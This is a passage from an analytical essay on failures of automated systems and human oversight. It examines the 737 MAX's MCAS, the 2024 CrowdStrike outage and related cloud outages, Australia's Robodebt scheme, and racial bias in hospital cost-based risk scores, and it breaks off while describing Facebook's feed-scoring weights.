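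Pilots had little chance of recognising MCAS, because neither their manuals nor their training mentioned it. In 2016 Boeing proposed leaving it out, arguing that it worked in the background and that existing procedures covered any failure, and the FAA agreed. Boeing had in mind the checklist for a "runaway stabilizer", one that keeps moving. But MCAS stopped whenever a pilot used the trim switches and started again five seconds after the pilot released them, so it did not look like a runaway.

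The false reading that made the program dangerous also set off other alarms, which kept the pilots too busy to diagnose the fault. Besides the stick shaker, the crew of flight 610 had warnings that the two pilots' airspeeds and altitudes disagreed, and a light for the system that controls how heavy the column feels. The first officer spent much of the flight finding and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed, while air traffic control issued eight changes of heading. The noise of the stick shaker may have drowned out the stabilizer's wheels, which turn beside the pilots' seats whenever the stabilizer moves. An estimate of reaction time based on the stabilizer alone leaves out these distractions.

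A warning that the two vanes disagreed would have pointed to the actual fault. Boeing meant this warning to be standard on every MAX, but because of a software error it worked only on planes with an optional gauge. About a fifth of airlines had chosen the gauge, and Lion Air was not one of them. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

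### Between the crashes

The FAA received the first analysis of flight 610's data on 4 November 2018, six days after the crash, and decided the next day that the fleet needed urgent action. On 7 November it ordered airlines to adopt a revised procedure for pilots facing a false activation. It also told Boeing to change the software but let the planes keep flying in the meantime.

The FAA says it drew confidence from the evening flight to Jakarta, which in its view showed that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the fault could deal with it. That inference was weak because the same aircraft crashed with the same fault the next morning, and the crew that had coped had an extra pilot.

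The House committee's staff titled their discussion of the risk analysis from this period "Gambling with the Public's Safety". Boeing's records allow a rough estimate of the risk. Over 17 years and 240 million flight hours, the company recorded 25 cases of the stick shaker activating on 737s during or shortly after take-off, mostly because of faulty vanes. If 4,000 MAXs each flew 2,000 hours a year, they would also reach 240 million hours in 30 years. At the old rate, about 25 crews would face a similar fault, and MCAS might be using the bad vane in half of those cases. The number of crashes would then depend on how many of those dozen or so crews worked out what was happening in time.

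Airlines kept adding planes while Boeing worked on the software. About 250 MAXs were in service at the time of the Lion Air crash, and nearly 400 by the time of the grounding, according to HeraldNet's *FAA spells out design changes needed in grounded 737 Max*. A program with a known error in its instructions was therefore running on about 150 more planes in under five months. In this case the error was detected quickly, and most of the delay came after that.

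On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi in clear weather. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the crew reported a flight control problem. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after tracking data and wreckage pointed to a link with the Lion Air crash.

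The official account, the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), came out almost four years after the March 2019 crash. It found that the probable cause was MCAS repeatedly pushing the nose down because of a false angle reading. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces this finding.

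The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) disputed parts of the report. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing comments that the Ethiopian bureau had left out, and the NTSB (2023) added more. It had already complained that the investigation neglected the pilots' performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* says design and certification mistakes created the conditions for the disaster, but that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance mattered even more.

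That dispute matters more for assigning blame than for judging whether pilots were an adequate safeguard. If the Ethiopian crew did perform badly, they did so four months after the FAA issued its revised procedure, which suggests that the procedure was too difficult for at least some crews.

### The redesign

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, after about 20 months on the ground. By then the agency had adopted a new rule for the stabilizer system, requiring that safe flight after any foreseeable failure not depend on how quickly the pilots carry out an emergency procedure. The table shows the main changes.

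| Change | Effect | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS compares both vanes | It switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time | Limited scope |
| One activation per event | It cannot act again until the angle has fallen well below the threshold | Limited scope |
| Cap on total movement | Pilots can always keep the plane level with the column alone | Limited scope |
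| Each flight computer checks the other | A computer that sends wrong stabilizer commands loses control of the stabilizer | Limited scope |
| Warning that the vanes disagree | It now works on every MAX | Human oversight |
| Eight new or revised procedures, and training on MCAS | Pilots know that the program exists and how to respond | Human oversight |

The vanes on flight 610 differed by about 21 degrees, nearly four times the new threshold, so the comparison would almost certainly have switched MCAS off. The comparison partly replaces an overseer, because it catches an error that the old program could not detect and does so without the pilots' attention. It would miss the error if both vanes were wrong by similar amounts, but the limits on MCAS's movements would still apply. Boeing's *737 Updates* describes the current system the same way and adds that pilots can override it at any time.

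MCAS can still run on one vane if the electronics detect that the other vane's circuit has failed. The FAA accepts this because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable and would cause only one activation.

None of these changes lets MCAS revise its goal. It still lowers the nose when the reading is high, and the new rules only determine when and how far it can do so. Comparing the two vanes' readings would have been enough to avoid the Lion Air crash, without any change to that goal. But switching MCAS off is acceptable only because the plane flies safely without it. The FAA had Boeing test the MAX's behaviour in stalls with and without the system, and the plane met the requirements either way.

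The new rule also led the FAA and Boeing to look for other failures that required a quick reaction from pilots. They found an extremely unlikely fault in the flight control computers that could also have moved the stabilizer wrongly. It played no part in either crash, and the computers check each other to catch it.

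## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. The update was for Falcon, software that watches computers for signs of attack, mostly in large organisations. MCAS failed on one aircraft at a time, but this update crashed many computers at once because every copy of Falcon handled the file in the same way. The case helps to show how wide deployment can increase the harm from a mistake.

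### One field too many

Falcon runs a program called a sensor on each computer. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the sensor went out in stages, first to CrowdStrike's own machines and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, the company sent small files of rules for detecting suspicious behaviour. It did not release these files in stages, and customers had much less control over when they arrived.

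CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule, which the company added to the sensor in February 2024. Rules of this type looked for attacks that abuse named pipes, which programs use to exchange data. The rule type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

For almost five months this made no difference. The test rules and the four real ones released in March and April had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never read the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern in that field. The sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, treated whatever came next in memory as an address, and crashed because the address was invalid.

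CrowdStrike's program checked every file before release, but it used the same definition, which listed 21 fields as correct. A stricter checker using that definition would also have passed the file, just as a more accurate thermostat set to 86 degrees would still have held the room at that temperature.

Loading the new file on a single test computer would probably have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the rule type in March with a different rule, and after that it trusted the checking program and the record of earlier releases. That record was misleading because none of the earlier rules had used the 21st field.

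The sensor also lacked a simple check to stop it from reading past the end of its list. CrowdStrike wrote one within a week of the crash.

### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the computers

If an ordinary application reads invalid memory, Windows can close it and keep running. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where code cannot fail and restart separately, so the whole computer stopped. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security companies accept this risk. A program in the kernel can monitor activity across the whole system, start before malicious software does, and is harder for attackers to switch off. Microsoft recommends that security companies keep only a small part of their products there and read updates in a separate program that can restart after a failure.

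CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, a quick response compared with the bottle factory's six months. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file, but many of the others kept crashing. Falcon loads early when a computer starts, so an affected machine could restart, read the bad file and crash again before it could download the corrected one. According to GeekWire, the remedy was to start the machine in safe mode, with most added software switched off, and delete the file. Someone usually had to do this at the machine itself. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

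The reply to the argument against tools depends on the assumption that most of the harm ends when people stop the tool. In this case, repairing the machines took far longer than withdrawing the update. If each machine had needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, repairing 8.5 million of them would have taken about 2.1 million hours, roughly a year of full-time work for a thousand people.

### Hospitals, airlines and banks

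The best measurements of the outage's effects come from hospitals. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) probed the internet addresses of American hospitals before, during and after the outage. They detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals for which they had data. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including systems for viewing scans, reading health records and monitoring fetuses. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8 percent were down for more than two days.

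The researchers could not see inside the hospitals, and staff may have worked around some failures. The timing still strongly suggests that the update caused the outages, since one of the two detection methods found 128 on 19 July, compared with an average of six a day in the preceding two weeks. The researchers did not measure whether patients were harmed.

Airlines cancelled thousands of flights worldwide, and United was still warning of delays the next day. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage disrupted about a quarter of the Fortune 500, including every airline on the list. It also disrupted about three-quarters of the top health care companies and banks, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

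The widely quoted estimate of $5.4 billion in losses comes from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024). It covers only direct losses at Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, so the worldwide total was presumably higher. Health care accounts for $1.94 billion, banking for $1.15 billion and airlines for $0.86 billion. The figure is a rough guide at best, because it comes from a model and Parametrix sells insurance against outages.

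Parametrix expected insurance to cover between $540 million and $1.08 billion of this loss. Fortune (2024) reported two other estimates of insured losses, $300 million to $1 billion from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and $400 million to $1.5 billion from the risk analytics firm CyberCube. The three ranges overlap considerably, but insured losses are a poor guide to the total because so many companies carry little insurance.

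Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected machines at 8.5 million, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. The damage was so widespread because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Limiting the number of copies of a tool would therefore leave much of the risk in place, since the risk also depends on who uses the tool and whether those users depend on one another.

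### When the backup has the same fault

Organisations often keep a spare computer in case the first one fails. This works well against a broken disk, since two disks rarely break at once, but badly against a faulty update, because a spare that runs the same software and receives the same file will crash too.

Mac and Linux computers running Falcon did not crash. Parametrix found that software companies, which mostly use Linux for their cloud services, were among the least affected. Running different software on different machines can also cause failures, as it did at Knight when one of its eight servers lacked the new code. Even so, a hospital that kept its emergency records on a different operating system could have used them during the outage.

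Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had a different problem with copies on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a program that drew up lists of internet addresses for a database service, and three identical copies of a second program that put the lists into effect. AWS ran three copies so that the work would continue if one failed. The outage happened like this:

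1. One copy checked that its list was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. A second copy put a much newer list into effect and began to delete old ones.
3. The first copy, whose check was now out of date, replaced the newer list with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted that old list, which removed every address for the database service in northern Virginia.

Each copy followed its instructions. The empty record left the system in a state that none of the copies could repair, so engineers had to fix it. They identified the problem after 50 minutes and restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but other services depended on the database, and the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. Customers with replicas of their data in other regions could still use them. AWS switched off the address programs worldwide until it could fix them.

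### Sending the update to 1 percent first

If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1 percent of the 8.5 million machines and watched them for an hour, at most 85,000 would have crashed. At 15 minutes per repair, the work would have taken about 21,000 hours instead of 2.1 million.

Whether CrowdStrike would have noticed the loss of 85,000 machines depends on how it monitored them. The company says the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so the loss could have looked like ordinary variation on a chart of all its customers. It would have been obvious on a chart of only the first group to receive the update.

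It is also safer to hold an update back from the second stage until the first machines have reported that they are working. CrowdStrike needed 78 minutes to withdraw the file even though millions of machines were crashing. If a second stage had started automatically after an hour unless someone objected, the file might have gone to everyone anyway.

Staged release is well suited to catching a fault like this one, which crashed machines quickly and in large numbers. A fault that crashed one machine in 10,000 would have hit eight or nine in the first group, and probably nobody would have noticed. An hour is also too short to catch a fault that appears after a week.

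CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages, waiting after each one, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. Microsoft has also agreed with makers of antivirus software on safe release practices.

### Updates that have to be fast

The main objection to staging an update is that attackers may use the technique it would catch while 99 percent of machines are still without it. CrowdStrike created its rule files so it could respond to new threats without waiting for a new version of the sensor.

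The harm from waiting depends on the update. If one update in 10,000 would crash every machine that received it, skipping the 1 percent stage would cause an average of about 840 extra crashes per update. Staging would then be worthwhile if attackers broke into fewer than 840 additional machines during the hour's delay. That threshold would be lower if a break-in does more harm than a crash. A fast-spreading attack could easily exceed it, but the update of 19 July was meant to gather data on possible new techniques, so waiting an hour would probably have done very little harm.

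Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, sends out updates quickly for the same reason, and it had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. Its software recognised automated visitors using a file that the company rebuilt every five minutes and sent across its whole network. Cloudflare (2025) explained that a change to database permissions had filled the file with duplicate entries. The software normally used about 60 entries and had a limit of 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, the software failed, and many websites showed error pages.

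A hard limit meant to control memory use caused the outage. Nobody had given the software a safe way to respond when a file was too large, such as continuing to use the previous file.

Rolling out the database change in stages also made the fault harder to diagnose. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. Staff suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's separately hosted status page went down by coincidence. An automated test had detected trouble within minutes, but it took about three hours to restore most traffic.

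On 5 December Cloudflare had another outage while protecting customers against a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) reported that it began releasing the protective change gradually, without harm. Engineers then found that an internal testing tool could not handle the change, and they switched the tool off through a system that reached every server within seconds. That triggered an old programming error, which disrupted about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes.

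Cloudflare sent the urgent change out slowly. The harmful change, which switched off the testing tool, went out fast, although no customer needed it to. An organisation can keep a fast route for emergencies and still send routine changes through the slow one. The outage also shows that an off switch needs testing, since Cloudflare had never used this one on that kind of rule.

By spring 2026 Cloudflare was releasing most configuration changes in stages and automatically reversing them if something went wrong. Its software now keeps the old file, where possible, if it cannot read a new one. The company says the November fault would now reach only a small percentage of traffic.

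The pressure to patch quickly has grown as AI finds more flaws. A run of outages in November 2026 led to speculation about a common cause, but *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported no evidence that the outages were linked or resulted from a cyberattack. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage of 11 November, which it blamed partly on a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. A network malfunction at the FAA stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours on 13 November. JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug on 16 November, and Apple reported a faulty internal update the next day.

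Only the outage at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, has been explicitly linked to the rush to patch software. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after patching, and that this had happened at the NSA on 17 November. The agency said only that a classified network had gone offline during scheduled routine maintenance. That same day, American authorities urged organisations to patch a flaw in Java, another widely used language, that a security startup had found with the help of AI.

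## Australia's automated welfare debts

The Australian government used a faulty rule to calculate welfare debts for more than four years, whereas CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes. The government's lawyers had questioned the rule even before the first debt notice went out.

The scheme, which Australians called Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019. It compared the income that people on benefits had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, it demanded money back. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview of the scheme.

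### Income averaging

Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. Employers gave the tax office only a person's total earnings for a longer period, often the whole financial year. The program divided this total evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method known as income averaging.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, from July to December, then loses her job and lives on benefits from January to June. She declares her income correctly. If her employer's record covers the full year, the program spreads her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, or A$500 each. She then appears to have hidden A$500 a fortnight while on benefits.

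Under a simple income test, her benefit might fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. The program would calculate that she received A$200 too much each fortnight, or A$2,600 over the half-year. The scheme often added a 10 percent penalty, which would bring the bill to A$2,860 even though she owes nothing.

Real cases were similar. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) covers complaints that Glenn investigated as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who handles complaints about the government. Ms H had left a job in November 2010 and then claimed benefits, but her employer's record covered the whole year, and she received a bill for A$5,874.53. Mr S, who had worked irregular shifts as a security guard, said he had claimed only when he had no work. When the website prompted him to confirm his annual income, he did so because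 the figure was right. The next day he received a letter saying he owed A$3,777.43. The department eventually reduced both debts to zero.

Averaging can also err in a recipient's favour. Glenn asked how often it did, and the department had never tried to estimate this. The errors fell more often on people with irregular pay, because averaged income is a good substitute for fortnightly income only when pay is steady. People usually claim benefits because their income has dropped, and many pick up some work while claiming. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, three-quarters of those affected were on Newstart or Youth Allowance. Between 20 and 40 percent of people on those benefits had earnings at the same time.

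### The checks that staff used to make

The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had been comparing its records with the tax office's since 2004. The comparisons revealed about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff had time to investigate about 20,000 of the most suspicious. An officer would look through the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, use legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Guidelines allowed averaging only after the officer had tried every other way to find the real figures.

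For 2016–17 the department planned about 783,000 reviews, 39 times as many as before. It stopped asking employers for records and left recipients to prove that they did not owe the money. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The department left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. Some people had moved and never saw a letter. If a recipient didn't reply, the program averaged their income and issued the debt.

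The department released the scheme in stages. It ran a pilot with 2,600 people in 2015, then had staff apply the new method by hand to 100,000 cases, and put about 1,000 cases through the online system in July 2016. In September it began sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the reviews it had previously done in a year.

According to the commission, nobody had properly evaluated the pilot or the manual stage. Only about 40 percent of people in the pilot had responded to the first letter, so the department could have worked out that the program would end up averaging most people's incomes. The department also recorded that only 45 people had appealed, which was below the normal rate. That was poor evidence that the debts were right, because people who don't receive a letter or can't follow the calculation are unlikely to appeal. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging,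 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

According to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It took some of this out of their benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. After refunds and other costs, the scheme lost A$565 million, according to the inquiry's figure cited in the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

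Debt collectors pursued people for money they did not owe, and the commission wrote that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". It heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

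### Who knew about the error

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy and law. The table shows how the warnings moved through both departments, according to the commission.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services say averaging may not be consistent with the law | Human Services continues to develop the scheme |
| February 2015 | A briefing tells two ministers that the law would have to change | Cabinet receives a proposal that leaves out averaging and says no new law is needed |
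| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press and a national welfare body report false debts | Ministers defend the scheme, and Social Services gets new in-house advice supporting averaging |
| By mid-2018 | Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rule that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | Human Services corrects those cases, does not appeal, and keeps averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice says averaging is not permissible | Nobody finalises the advice or acts on it |
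| March 2019 | Government lawyers say averaging cannot establish the debt in a Federal Court case, *Masterton* | Human Services recalculates that debt as zero, hoping to end the case |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General says averaged income cannot prove a debt without further evidence | The government settles a second case, *Amato*, and in November stops relying on averaging alone |

People at Knight and Citigroup needed minutes to find the errors. In Australia, the lawyers had identified the error before the scheme began, so almost all of the delay was in acting on it.

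That may be a little harsh on the officials of 2014, since the first advice was tentative and nobody had yet seen the results. Beach says the position may not have been clear in March 2015 but certainly was by 2017. Even counting only from January 2017, most of the harm was avoidable. By then the online system had issued 99,404 debts based on averaging, and the pilot and manual stage had added at most about 103,000. So at least 230,000 of the 433,000 people, more than half, received their first such debt later.

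Several overseers examined the scheme. Glenn reported in April 2017 that its debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department. He had checked the program against its own business rules, which it followed. Checking it that way was the same kind of mistake CrowdStrike made when it tested a file against a faulty definition. Glenn criticised the letters and the website, and urged the department to test a sample of debts. But he did not address whether averaging was lawful, although he had seen the 2014 advice. Ministers then used his report to answer their critics.

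iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* quotes the inquiry's finding that public servants engaged in "behaviour designed to mislead and impede the Ombudsman". IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports the inquiry's finding that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, knew the proposal to Cabinet was misleading and "chose to stay silent". Campbell called it an oversight.

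The tribunal got the law right but could correct only the debts that people brought to it. To challenge a debt, a person had to understand a calculation that the notice did not explain and have the confidence to dispute it. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, so one person's success did little to help others. Its position was similar to that of the captain of Lion Air flight 610, who kept reversing MCAS's movements while the instruction behind them stayed in force.

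Unlike Knight, which was losing its own money by the second, Human Services had a reason to keep going. Each false debt counted towards the promised savings, so the more mistakes the program made, the better the figures looked. For years the losses fell on people with little influence over the department. The savings forecasts eventually failed, partly because the website worked so badly that the department had to take on many temporary staff to answer questions, but the scheme continued.

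### Refunds and settlements

The minister for government services announced the end of debts based only on averaging on 19 November 2019, and recipients began a class action the same day. In May 2020 the government said it would refund what people had paid on averaged debts and cancel what they still owed. It settled the class action that November for about A$112 million, on top of the refunds. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, this money was for interest and legal costs.

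Evidence from the Royal Commission led the recipients' lawyers to appeal, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland said this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, together with a new claim that officials had misused public office.

About 125,000 people will share the money, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The average share is roughly A$3,500 after the A$35 million commission for the company that funded the lawsuit. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says fixed payments should go out between October 2026 and March 2027. People who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

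### A failure of government or of the tool

Defenders of such tools can reasonably say that none of this was the program's fault. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, says the machine did not fail and blames people for misjudging what it could do. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) traces the rule to a political culture in which the minister for social services was seen as a "welfare cop".

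The manual stage is good evidence for this view. For about a year, staff processed 100,000 cases by hand, averaging people's incomes just as the program later did. Having a person handle each case gives little protection if that person has to follow the same bad rule.

But automation made things worse. In the manual stage, everyone who responded spoke to an officer who could listen to an explanation and enter the right figures. The online system removed most of those conversations. IDM quotes the inquiry's conclusion that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did".

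Automation also removed an unintended limit on the number of reviews. While each review took hours of an officer's time, the department could do only about 20,000 a year, so a bad rule could not have affected very many people. When staff stopped checking with employers but still did the work by hand, the number of reviews rose about fivefold, to 100,000 in a year. The plan to automate them accounted for a further eightfold increase. Dropping the checks and automating the work both mattered a great deal, though their separate effects can only be estimated roughly because staffing may also have changed.

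The program could not have detected the problem. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the inquiry's description of it as "extremely rigid", with rules that stayed in place until people changed them. That fits the first half of the argument against tools, but not the claim that people notice problems late. People noticed this one early, and the harm was still enormous. The argument would be stronger if that claim were broadened to people noticing late or failing to act.

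The reply that people can stop a tool once they recognise a mistake has the same gap, because it holds only if those with the power to stop the tool want to. Here, those people benefited from the tool's mistakes. They could have stopped it at any time, since nothing in the program prevented them, and a minister eventually did so with an announcement. Limiting the tool's scope had the same problem, because the department chose the scope and wanted as many reviews as possible.

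A program able to question the rule would probably have changed little unless it could also have refused to issue the debts. It would have added one more warning to those from the lawyers, the tribunal and the press. A simple hard limit, such as one blocking any debt without a payslip or an employer's confirmation of fortnightly pay, would have done more. The law already required the department to use actual fortnightly income, but the software did not enforce this, so in practice officials could dismiss the requirement as they could a warning.

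Many of the Royal Commission's recommendations are about how the departments work, such as attaching any legal advice about the need for new laws to Cabinet proposals. Others would make it easier for people outside the departments to find and challenge mistakes, by publishing significant tribunal decisions and the rules that automated systems follow, and by giving an independent body the power to audit those systems. As of September 2026, a member of parliament was proposing a law to require human oversight and rights of review (Wright, 2026, *No more Robodebt*). Terry Carney is a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped prompt the 2018 legal advice. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that the reforms so far better protect individual rights but do little about the more powerful structural reasons for such schemes.

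## Programs that pursued a substitute measure: hospital risk scores and social media feeds

Robodebt's income averaging was unlawful, but a poor substitute measure is harder to spot when it is legal, convenient and accurate by the usual tests. American hospitals used such a measure to choose patients for extra care, and social media companies use another to decide which posts billions of people see first. In both cases the programs worked as designed.

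### Predicting cost to find illness

Many American hospitals give extra help to patients with complicated health problems, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments with a primary care doctor. This help is expensive, so hospitals use software to pick the patients who need it most. Such tools score about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one widely used product and was published in *Science* in October 2019.

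The program used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, treatments and medicines, to predict what the patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use the patient's race. At the hospital in the study, a score in the top 3 percent automatically put a patient forward for the extra help. A score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider the patient for it.

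A patient's bills depend on how much care the patient gets as well as how much the patient needs. Suppose two women have the same diabetes and kidney disease. One sees a specialist every month and has bills of $9,000 a year. The other cannot get time off work, misses appointments and has bills of $7,000. The program would tend to give the first woman the higher score, although the second may be in more danger. Cost had looked like a sensible measure because sick people use more care, insurers record every payment, and hospitals ran these schemes partly to save money.

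Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. The researchers suggest that poverty explains part of it, since poorer patients may lack transport or childcare. Distrust of the health system and doctors' biases may also contribute. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, those with a Black doctor accepted more of the preventive care offered.

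Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

Yet the program predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong, and the industry judged these programs the same way. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

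The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how many places Black patients had lost. They repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient just above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A real program would probably achieve a smaller increase, because the simulation used how ill the patients turned out to be.

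A more practical test was to train three new programs on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each program scored highest.

| Quantity predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
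| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

When the program predicted illness instead of total cost, the Black share of the group it selected nearly doubled, and the group had more of the illness that the hospital wanted to treat. Its predictions of cost were less accurate. The learning method stayed the same, which suggests that the target was the main problem.

Doctors made many of the enrollment decisions but did little to correct the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have made it 26.9 percent. Doctors see patients one at a time, and this error was visible only when thousands were compared. Administrative rules also affected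 who could enroll, so the doctors may not be entirely to blame.

The researchers contacted the program's maker only after finishing their analysis. The maker repeated it on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients. The researchers and the maker then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. According to NIHCM, a health care foundation that funded the study, the researchers also offered free help to remove bias from other health programs.

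### Risk scores since 2019

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) points out that the original study covered only one program at one academic hospital. The maker's own analysis largely answers this objection for the program's scores, but not for the doctors' decisions, which may have been different at other hospitals.

One product had changed, but five years later *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) still described such programs as often predicting future spending. The paper examines how the choice of input data matters when the target is only a substitute for medical need. More data usually helps a program predict its target, even if that target is a poor one. For example, knowing how far a patient lives from a clinic might improve the prediction of cost but worsen the selection of sick patients.

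*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) reports that there was no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether a hospital program in use would worsen inequalities between groups.

A better target does not help if the data are at fault. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) describes a risk score that ignored race and underestimated the risk for Black participants. One reason was that records of family illness were less complete for some racial groups than for others. Leaving race out hid this gap, even though it sounds like the fair choice. Taking race into account raised Black participants' share of the higher-risk half from 66.1 to 74.4 percent.

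### How a feed scores posts

In late 2017 Facebook had a business problem: users were liking, commenting on and resharing posts less than before. The company responded with a new measure called "meaningful social interactions". Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, which drew on internal documents, reports that Facebook devised the first version in just over a month, using its own data and a survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries.

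From early 2018, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a comment of about five words or more was worth 30. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) gives the same values, but the two accounts differ on whether accepting an event invitation earned 15 points or 30.

A simple feed could score a post by predicting how many responses of each kind it will get, multiplying each number by the weight for that kind of response, and adding the results. Facebook's real feed made predictions for each user and also used other signals. The table applies the 2018 weights to two invented posts, each shown to 1,000 people. One is a photo of a nurse's retirement party, and the other calls the town's teachers lazy.

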